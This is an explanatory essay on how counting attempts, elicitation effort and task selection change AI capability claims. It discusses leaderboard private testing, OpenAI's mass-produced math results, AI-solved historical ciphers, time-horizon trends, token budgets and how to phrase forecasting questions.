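A record of past gains, like most other claims about what AI can do, will mislead if people report successes without counting attempts. When a model solves a problem, readers need to know how many times it tried and how many other problems it tried. When it fails, they need to know how much effort the testers made. Most tasks have no result because nobody has tested a model on them.

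### One success in many tries

Suppose a model solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 50 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. 35 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 149 give a 95% chance.

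This p belongs to a single task, and using an average over many tasks instead can give a very wrong answer. Suppose a model's average success rate across 50 tasks is 2%. If it has a 2% chance on each task, 50 attempts per task will solve about 32 of them. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other 49, 50 attempts per task will still solve only one. A tester can tell these cases apart by running each task several times and checking whether the successes fall on the same tasks.

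A rare success is useful only if someone can pick it out from the failures. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and 2% of attempts succeed, so a success costs $500 on average. If software can check each answer for a cent, the total hardly changes. If an expert needs a day and $1,000 to check each answer, checking adds $50,000, and it may be cheaper to have the expert do the task. So a model that succeeds once in 50 tries can, for practical purposes, prove a theorem if it writes the proofs in a form that software can check, but it can't diagnose a patient with that success rate.

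The checker also has to be accurate. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 2%, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will pass 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones, the share rises to 95%. The rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers has to be well below the model's success rate, or extra attempts will mostly add wrong answers that pass the check.

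### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers can select among many models just as a user can select among many answers. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names before deciding which to release.

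In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies had tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none in that period.

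As with the best of several tuning runs, the variant with the highest score is probably both better and luckier than average. The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

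Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model on the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores exploits that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average.

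New votes reduce this error, but how fast depends on whether the old votes still count. If the leaderboard pools 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it, about half of the 22 points remain. With 20,000 new votes, about 2 points remain. Counting only the votes cast after the choice removes the error at once. LMArena planned a milder remedy. If more than 10 models had been in private testing in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

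The rest of the gain comes from finding a better variant, and more votes won't remove it. LMArena doesn't want to remove it, because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable when judging one developer's work, but comparisons between developers still reflect unequal effort. LMArena says that any developer may enter as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that it has published its rules since March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could enter many variants. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and, by LMArena's count, had nine models in private testing in early 2025.

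The chosen variant may also be better only at winning votes. In April 2025, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). Fresh votes would have confirmed that version's high score without showing how good the public version was. The site, now called Arena, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the model if the two differ (Arena, 2026).

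Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. Publishing every score would help readers more, because they could see how many variants a company tested to get its best score.

### 372 problems out of about 4,000

Published mathematical results may also leave out failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it does affect the success rate and the cost per solution. At $2,000 per problem,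 each solution cost $2,000 if OpenAI tried only those ten, but $200,000 if it tried 1,000, a success rate of 1%.

OpenAI's next release did include the number of problems attempted, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on October 6, then withdrew three because of a sign error. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

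The success rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
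| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The number of attempts also changes the cost of each solution. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI made about 17 attempts per full solution, so if failed attempts cost the same, each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap for a problem that professional mathematicians had left open.

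A success rate also depends on which problems were attempted. Leech and colleagues note that 9.3% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but comparing the two figures can show whether the model did worse than expected only if the two lists were equally hard. A list chosen by someone other than the developer is better evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, an outside set of research problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) covers every attempt, and the company thought at least five were probably correct. It had at first believed a sixth was correct too, but changed its mind after experts examined it. The effort also differed, because OpenAI's staff interacted with the models by hand.

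The 3,628 unsuccessful attempts in the October release are harder to interpret. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance, 50 independent attempts at each would bring progress on 99% of the list. This is implausible because some of the problems are surely much harder than others. At the other extreme, the model might succeed on the same 372 problems every time and never on the rest. A second attempt at 200 of the unsolved problems, chosen at random, would help show which case is closer to the truth. It would produce about 19 new results if the chances were equal and none at the other extreme.

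### How much a failure should change an estimate

Let p now stand for the probability, before the test, that the model has a capability. Let d be the probability that this much effort would reveal the capability if the model has it. A failure can happen in two ways. Either the model has the capability and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or the model lacks it, with probability 1 − p. If a model without the capability can't pass by luck, then:

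P(capable | failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

With p = 0.5, a failure in a careless test with d = 0.1 lowers the estimate only to 0.47. A failure in a thorough test with d = 0.9 lowers it to 0.09. The starting estimate matters too:

| Estimate before the test | After failure, d = 0.1 | After failure, d = 0.5 | After failure, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
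| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

After the model fails a thorough test, someone who had good reason to expect success should still think it has nearly a 50% chance of being capable (bottom right value).

More attempts raise d. If a capable model would succeed in 2% of its attempts, d is 0.02 for one attempt and 0.64 for fifty. If the estimate starts at 0.5, one failure lowers it to 0.49, and fifty failures lower it to 0.27. But this assumes that the attempts fail independently, which they don't if they share a defect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the harness makes success impossible, as an unsuitable harness nearly did in some ARC-AGI-3 games. Then d can't exceed 0.5, and even a thousand failures in that harness can't lower the estimate below 0.33. Changing the harness would be more informative than another thousand attempts.

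Testers can estimate d by running the same test on tasks the model has already done under better conditions. If the model succeeds on 6 of 20 such tasks with a plain prompt, d is about 0.3. This estimate is probably too high for other tasks, because the abilities people have already found tend to be easier to elicit.

For a task that nobody has tried, d is zero and the formula leaves the estimate at p. People often treat the absence of a success as a failure instead. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) of Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports spending months trying to get various models to solve an important unsolved cipher, without one verified solution. Then Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. This doesn't prove that the older models couldn't have solved it, since Jaff doesn't report that any of them had tried this cipher and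 thinks they would not necessarily have failed.

### Ciphers that had waited for centuries

Jaff published this result at the end of August 2026, and many more followed. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports dozens of new solutions from general-purpose models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. In the best-known case, the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which took the model six hours.

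The 217 years the letter went unread don't measure how hard it was to decipher. It had been ignored in an online archive, and a person without digital tools might have deciphered it in only weeks. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, so they leave many such ciphers unattempted.

The cipher that Fable solved was simpler still, once someone had seen the trick. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers at the end of a book by Sir Thomas Urquhart, printed just after 32 numbered petitions. Each number in a line gives the position of a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letters of those words spell out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. A similar rule, with pages in place of petitions, then decoded all but nine letters of a longer cryptogram by Urquhart. Jaff doesn't consider this an extraordinary feat of codebreaking and thinks the cipher had gone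 unsolved for lack of human attention.

These cases suggest that much of the wave came from new effort. Older models could also do some of this work. In a June 2026 study, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues showed that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, could solve selected examples of encrypted postcards, most of which use simple substitution ciphers.

Some evidence also points to new capability. Solutions began arriving in large numbers after stronger models were released, and Jaff's months of failures came before that. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Astra worked from one blurry scan of a page in a 1969 journal. It both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. Church thought that AI's main contribution was persistence. A model that can work productively for six hours is more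 capable than one that gets stuck after ten minutes, but it also makes sustained effort much easier for everyone who uses it.

Even complete records would not give a unique split between the two causes. Let T be the number of ciphers that people try and r the share that they solve. Suppose people tried models on 10 ciphers in spring and solved 2, then tried 50 in autumn and solved 30. The rise of 28 can be split in two ways:

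- (50 − 10) × 20% + 50 × (60% − 20%) = 8 from more attempts + 20 from a higher success rate
- (50 − 10) × 60% + 10 × (60% − 20%) = 24 from more attempts + 4 from a higher success rate

Extra attempts help much more with the new models than with the old ones, so the answer depends on which change we count first. The success rate itself may also have risen because people had learned to write better prompts.

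It would be more informative to give the ciphers solved in autumn to the models available in spring, with the same prompts and token budget and no web search. The older models finished training before the solutions appeared, so they could not have memorised them. If they solved most of the ciphers, the wave of solutions was mainly due to effort. On the present evidence, many of these ciphers had probably gone unsolved for lack of attention, while better models explain a good part of why the solutions arrived in September and not in spring. The ciphers that remain on Tomokiyo's list would be a harder test, because he thinks there is less relevant data for them.

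### Where effort gathers

Jaff told Fable to avoid ciphers with several plausible answers and the very hardest ciphers, such as Kryptos K4, which has a long history of serious attempts. This is sensible for anyone who wants a solution that others will believe. But the success rate on ciphers chosen this way would be far higher than the rate for unsolved ciphers in general.

Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, looks for the same features in a historical question suitable for AI: experts have already identified it, the data are online, custom software can help and, above all, someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, says that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. A question about why an empire declined has none of these advantages, so people seldom put it to a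 model and announce the result.

Money and prestige attract effort too. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a famous prize. Few people would spend as much to test whether a model can settle a dispute between neighbours.

People also put more effort into problems where success already seems close. Scientific American describes AI companies searching the mathematical literature for open problems that their models can solve. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The reputation then persists because few people test it. Results from the October release hint at this. Leech and colleagues count 90 of its apparent proofs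 among the "top 500" open problems in a ranking made by AI. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them, about twice the rate for the whole list. Fame may have deterred people from problems that were easier than they looked, or OpenAI may have spent more on the famous ones.

Uneven effort can create a pattern of strengths and weaknesses where none exists. Imagine two fields with 100 tasks each, in which a model can do exactly half of the tasks:

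| | Answers easy to check | Answers hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that testing reveals the ability (d) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Successes seen | 45 | 10 |
| Failures that hide an ability | 5 of 55 | 40 of 90 |

The model appears to be 4.5 times as good in the first field. Dividing each field's successes by d gives the correct figure of 50 for both (45/0.9 and 10/0.2). In practice, nobody knows d this precisely. If d could be anything from 0.15 to 0.4 in the second field, the model can do between 25 and 67 of those tasks, so it may or may not be weaker there.

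Some of the unevenness is real, because developers prefer to train models on tasks that software can mark automatically. A model may therefore really be better at mathematics than at advising a grieving family. Because mathematics is also easier to test, test results then exaggerate the difference.

Reports of failures need a count of attempts as much as reports of successes do, because people who collect failures can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model answers 99% of simple questions correctly. Someone who asks it 200 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and the post that spreads online will show that answer without the other 199.

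### Choosing tasks without following enthusiasm

A tester who wants to know how well a model does in a whole field has to choose tasks in a way that doesn't depend on how promising they look.

- Start from a list that somebody made for another purpose, such as a year of job tickets or a journal's collection of open problems, and draw from it at random.
- If the list contains few tasks of a neglected kind, draw extra ones from that group and then weight the results by the group's true size.
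- Fix the prompts, token budget and number of attempts before the first run, and publish every outcome.
- Set aside money for grading. Tasks that need two experts to judge an answer will otherwise drop out of the sample for the same reason that people neglected them in the first place.
- Rerun a random part of the failures with much more effort, to estimate d.

Suppose an insurance office has a list of 600 tasks. Enthusiasts on the staff have tried a model on 90 of them and succeeded on 60, so people in the office say it can do two thirds of the work. A tester draws 50 of the 510 untried tasks at random and gives the model the same help. It succeeds on 10, or 20%. The best estimate for the whole list at that level of effort is 60 + 0.2 × 510 = 162 tasks, or 27%.

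The tester then picks 20 of the 40 failures at random and reruns them with ten times the effort, and 4 succeed. This suggests that the model can do about 8 of the 40 failed tasks, and so about 18 of the 50 tasks overall. The value of d for the original effort was therefore about 10/18, or 0.56. Applying 18/50 to the untried tasks gives about 184 that the model can do. That brings the total to 244, or 41% of the list, not counting any of the enthusiasts' 30 failures that might succeed if rerun.

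The 41% is uncertain, because with 4 successes in 20 reruns, the share of failed tasks that the model was able to do could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. A bigger sample would narrow this range, but even 50 random tasks show that the office's two thirds came mostly from choosing promising tasks. If the model had solved none of the 50, the tester still could not have ruled out that it would solve about 30 of the 510 with the same effort.

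## Correcting a trend and the forecast drawn from it

A trend line joins scores from different years, and the effort behind the scores usually changes along with the models. The formula that split the gap between models A and B can also split a change over time. Suppose testers ran the best model of an earlier date, M1, at effort e1, and the best model of a later date, M2, at effort e2:

S(M2, e2) − S(M1, e1) = [S(M2, e1) − S(M1, e1)] + [S(M2, e2) − S(M2, e1)]

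Better models account for the first bracket and extra effort for the second. A published trend usually shows only the sum.

Scores can rise over time without any new models if testers put more effort into elicitation. In the earlier example from AISI, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 points to a model's score. A tester who doubled the budget every six months would therefore see the same model gain almost 11 points a year.

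A fixed budget has the opposite problem if newer models need more tokens to show what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on five, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four. A small budget captures gains in efficiency but misses part of the improvement, because many of the newly solved tasks were hard ones, which tend to need more tokens. On AISI's long simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

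A tight time limit can also exaggerate progress if newer systems are mainly faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found a similar effect when comparing harnesses. At TerminalBench's default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex than in a harness called Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the models had more time, which suggests that much of it reflected speed rather than ability.

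### Estimating a time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and gave each model about eight attempts at each one. For each model, they then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

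P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and the fit chooses h and β to match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its β was close to 1.

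A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

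Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date. Horizons doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it lowers the right-hand end of this curve and shortens the horizon.

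### Twenty times the tokens, seven times the horizon

AISI tracks the 80% horizon on a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 it estimated this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. AISI knows that the small budget understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results are comparable over time and because the best models otherwise succeed too often to calculate a horizon.

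In its later work on computing budgets, AISI estimated that using 50 million tokens raised the horizon of the best models at the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper.

These figures give a rough picture of how the gap opened up. Suppose the 4.7-month doubling time also applies to the past year. A trend 60% steeper then has a doubling time of 4.7/1.6, or about 2.9 months. Working back from the 2-hour and 14-hour figures gives the horizons a year earlier:

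| Budget | A year earlier | Now | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens at both dates | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 4.7 months |
| 50 million tokens at both dates | 49 minutes | 14 hours | 2.9 months |
| 2.5 million, then 50 million | 20 minutes | 14 hours | 2.2 months |

Tests run with the small budget miss some of the progress that tests run with the large budget detect. But a series that switches from the small budget to the large one shows faster progress than a series that uses either budget throughout.

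The larger budget multiplied the horizon by about 2.4 a year ago and by 7 now, so no single factor can convert one series into the other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* suggests a reason. In every release period it covers, performance levelled off after some number of tokens, but that number was higher for later releases. A budget that was large enough for a 2024 model may therefore be too small for a 2026 model.

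We can also express the effect of the budget as time. Going from 2 hours to 14 is a sevenfold rise, or about 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7), which would take about 13 months at 4.7 months each. Giving the best models 20 times as many tokens therefore raised their measured horizon by about as much as 13 months of progress would at the lower budget. Anyone who used the 2.5-million-token trend to predict when attackers would reach a given horizon should expect well-funded attackers to reach it about a year sooner.

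This equivalence is only rough. With the 2.9-month doubling time, the same 2.8 doublings take about 8 months instead of 13. The 4.7-month figure also predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than the trend predicted.

The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. When AISI described its tasks, only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. The estimate therefore probably relies on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the longest task. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks reveal little about its limit.

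Two systems with the same horizon can have different abilities. A model released 13 months later might solve tasks that the current one can't solve at any budget, and would need only a twentieth of the tokens to reach the same horizon.

### Same tokens, same money or best available

There are three common ways to build a series of results over time, and each answers a different question.

| Series | Question it answers | What it gets wrong |
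|---|---|---|
| Same tokens for every model | How much have models improved in this setting? | Misses gains that appear only at larger budgets |
| Same money for every model | What can a buyer get for this price? | Counts cheaper tokens as better models |
| Best system at each date | What has anyone shown that AI can do? | Counts extra effort as better models |

Testing every model with the same token budget comes closest to isolating differences between the models, but the resulting trend depends on the budget chosen. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the trend at several budgets, as AISI did.

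A same-money series lets the number of tokens rise as prices fall. If the price per token halves every year, a $10 budget that buys 2 million tokens this year will buy 4 million next year and 8 million the year after. The extra tokens should count in an estimate of what a buyer can get, but not in an estimate of how much the models have improved.

Testers can build this kind of series without new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed completed runs of security agents with a cap of $0.80 per attempt. Some of its cost calculations included paid web searches, which a token count would have missed. Scores on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, rose unevenly with the budget. On a test of defensive work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

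A best-available series is the right one for claims about the capability frontier, but the effort behind each point can vary widely. The series can also omit capable models that nobody tested. In May 2026, METR's time-horizons page had no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

Later points on the trend can also cost more to produce without readers noticing. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that people extrapolate the horizon trend without knowing what the work costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Both can be right if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue in a passage METR quotes, a fixed level of capability gets dramatically cheaper while performance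 at the frontier keeps getting more expensive.

### Running old models again

If past testers used too little effort, the most direct correction is to test the old models again with current methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did this with new testing software and a task set expanded from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that of another fell from 5.4 to 3.5. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

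METR concludes that most of this change in the estimates came from the new tasks and from chance, so it would be wrong to credit it to better elicitation. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and the new software, and the differences were fairly small and went in both directions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, while the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Without this separate test, nobody could have distinguished the effect of the software from the effects of the new tasks and chance.

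METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed major changes to how they use tools. METR therefore kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust, because both versions share their three earliest points.

A conversion factor from models tested both ways can fill such gaps, but the factor can differ greatly between models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. Applying the same increase to the version of GPT-4 that started at 8.5 minutes would give about 13 minutes, but the re-test gave 3.6. A factor should come from models of similar ability, and the chart should mark the converted points.

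Testers can make future corrections easier by running today's models with a large budget and saving the full records. They can later rescore those runs at lower caps, but nobody can extend a run after the company withdraws the model.

Re-testing also changes what the series measures. Testing a 2023 model in a 2026 harness shows what the model was capable of, but nobody in 2023 could have used that harness. The original score is a better measure of what people could do with AI in 2023.

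### A forecast with two levels of effort

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they tested 17 models in one simple harness on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

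They made each forecast in two steps, using a straight line to predict the best model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that rating. They checked the method on 38 older models by fitting it to earlier releases and predicting later ones. For the best models, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. The ratings are subject to the selection effects described earlier.

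Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best reported scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions for January 2026 from 421 people who took AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The table also includes RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best reported score |
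|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey's medians missed in the same directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

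Elicitation effort may explain part of the miss on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts were only 11 points apart, which they suggested was because few people had yet worked on eliciting good scores. Their "high" forecast therefore assumed that this neglect would continue. The 82% score may reflect much more effort, better models than expected, or both. Epoch AI's summary doesn't give the token budget or number of attempts behind it, and *CT0* (2026) warns against plotting a best-of-several Cybench result on the same axis as a single attempt at a fixed budget.

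RE-Bench is an even poorer check of the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues based their 0.73 on METR's results, which involved little elicitation, whereas the 1.13 is the best reported score, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them.

These outcomes are all best reported scores, so they don't directly test the low forecasts. Indirect evidence suggests that the 54% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too low. In the harness survey described earlier, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored at least 73% in all three harnesses covered, although those harnesses may have allowed many more than 50 messages. Running a late-2025 model in the original simple harness would test the forecast directly.

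Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. For SWE-bench Verified, they expected this around March 2026 with high elicitation and January 2028 with low elicitation, a difference of 22 months. They warned that both forecasts might be too conservative, because neither accounted for the possibility that effort would grow, with models using much more computing power per task.

### Forecasting capability and effort separately

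A forecaster can include that growth with a procedure of five steps.

1. Fit a trend to models that all had the same effort, such as 5 million tokens in one harness.
2. Test at least the newest models at several budgets, to measure how much each doubling of effort adds.
3. Forecast effort from its own evidence, such as token prices, published testing budgets and the number of teams working on the benchmark.
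4. Combine the forecasts along with their uncertainty.
5. Publish the fixed-effort forecast as well, so that people can later check which part was wrong.

For a time horizon, it is easiest to work in doublings. Let m be the number of doublings that better models will bring at fixed effort, k the number of times effort will double, and g the horizon doublings gained per doubling of effort. Then:

total doublings = m + g × k

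In AISI's result for the best models, the budget rose by a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, and the horizon rose by 2.8 doublings, so g was roughly 0.65.

In an invented example, the best model has an 80% horizon of 1 hour on data-cleaning tasks when given 5 million tokens. At that budget, the horizon has doubled every six months, so m is 2 for the coming year. The forecaster expects token budgets to quadruple, so k is also 2. If g is 0.5, the total is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 doublings, and the forecast is 8 hours. If the budget stayed at 5 million tokens, the forecast would be 4 hours.

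Now suppose that m has a standard deviation of 0.5 and k has one of 1. If g is known exactly, the variance of the total is:

Var(m) + g² × Var(k) + 2g × Cov(m, k)

The last term is zero if surprises in models and effort are independent. The variance is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 doublings. Assuming a normal distribution, the 80% interval runs from about 4.3 to 15 hours. But a surprisingly good model may be given larger budgets. With a correlation of 0.5 between m and k, the interval widens to between 3.7 and 17 hours.

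The value of g is also uncertain and may rise if newer models make better use of extra tokens. If g is 0.7, the forecast becomes 10.6 hours instead of 8.

The most likely mistake is counting effort twice. If the six-month doubling time came from a chart of the best reported results, it already includes past growth in token budgets, and adding g × k would count that growth again. The formula works only when m comes from a fixed-effort series.

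### Writing the effort into the question

"Will AI score 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2027?" is a poor forecasting question because two people who agree about the models can still give different answers. One may be assuming a single attempt, and the other a team with a million dollars.

Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction-market question about RE-Bench based on AI Digest's survey, is much more specific. It permits any harness and other elicitation techniques, provided the AI system has no systematic unfair advantage over the human participants. For example, the system can't use the internet if the participants couldn't. The system may use the best of several automatically scored attempts, because the participants could also see their scores. Computing for a task may cost no more than paying a human to do it equally well.

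The wage limit gives every model the same amount of money, so the number of tokens allowed rises as prices fall. That works for testing whether AI can compete with human workers, but evaluators studying the models themselves should cap tokens instead.

Even under these terms, the question was about the original seven tasks, but the reported result covered only five. The result also depended on somebody choosing to test the best models, so a low score could have meant either that AI was weak or that nobody had tested them.

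A better question specifies the benchmark version, the models, the harnesses, the token or money limit, the number of attempts, and any feedback. It also states who will run the test and what happens if they don't. For example:

> Will any model released before 1 December 2027 solve at least 70% of the 120 tasks in version 2 of the benchmark, averaged over five runs per task? Each run may use up to 20 million tokens, in either the benchmark's standard harness or one that the model's developer offers to all customers. Models get no internet access and no feedback on answers. The organisers will test the five models that rank highest on a named index on 1 December 2027. If they test fewer than three, the question is void.

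The organisers could ask a second question about the same tasks, with a limit of $1,000 per task for any method. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much people expect extra effort to matter.

### When the raw trend already includes effort

A forecaster might object that this correction is unnecessary because elicitation effort has always grown. Past scores would already reflect that growth, and extending the raw trend would automatically include future growth.

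Some evidence supports this objection. Horizons grew at a fairly steady exponential rate from 2019 to early 2025, even though testers went from asking GPT-2 simple questions to running agents with tools. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the best reported scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly (for FrontierMath, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%). The raw trend is a sensible starting point for a one-year forecast of the best score anyone will report.

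A forecast from the raw trend stays reliable only while effort keeps growing at the same rate and bringing similar gains. Suppose the measured horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, with two of those doublings coming from better models and one from token budgets that quadruple every year. If budgets then stop growing, the horizon will double only twice a year. Over two years, it will rise 16-fold instead of the 64-fold forecast from the raw trend.

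Token budgets might well stop growing at that rate, because quadrupling every year for five years multiplies them by 1,024. At constant prices, an attempt that costs $10 today would then cost $10,240. If the price per token also fell by a factor of four each year, the attempt would still cost $10, and budgets could keep growing. The objection therefore depends heavily on future prices, which a raw trend in scores does not measure.

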